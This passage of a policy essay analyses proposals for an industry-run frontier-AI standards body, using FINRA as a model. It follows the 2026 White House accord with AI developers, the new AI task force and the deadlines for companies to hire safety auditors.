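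FINRA also shows how a body outside government can handle removal. A President cannot simply dismiss one of its governors. The governors can remove a colleague by a two-thirds vote, and the SEC can remove one only after a hearing and a finding of serious wrongdoing, such as a wilful violation of securities law.

The President could still influence the decisions. FINRA's rules generally need the SEC's approval, and after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will. Similarly, experts on an AI body under the SEC would keep their seats, but people the President controls could reject their standards.

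Removing that supervision would create a legal problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market without government review would face the same objection. A body that only published voluntary standards would be much weaker, though safer from that challenge.

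### What the White House did next

The plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), and the three companies decided to set up a body without government supervision. OpenAI confirmed in September that they were working together on an idea from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear.

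At the end of September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) agreed on four commitments, including independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a decision to keep the self-regulatory approach.

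In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton had supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton would probably give the companies implicit permission to regulate themselves.

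Nguyen wants the companies' body to admit other members, including public-interest groups and the hospitals and banks that use frontier models. These members could object in public or go to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. That would give outsiders some influence without a vote, but only if the overseer were willing to disagree with the companies.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, whose council includes the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, two of the companies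 that signed the accord.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

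The auditors will depend on the companies much as an at-will board member depends on a governor. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the published deadlines do not limit its freedom to replace one whose findings it dislikes.
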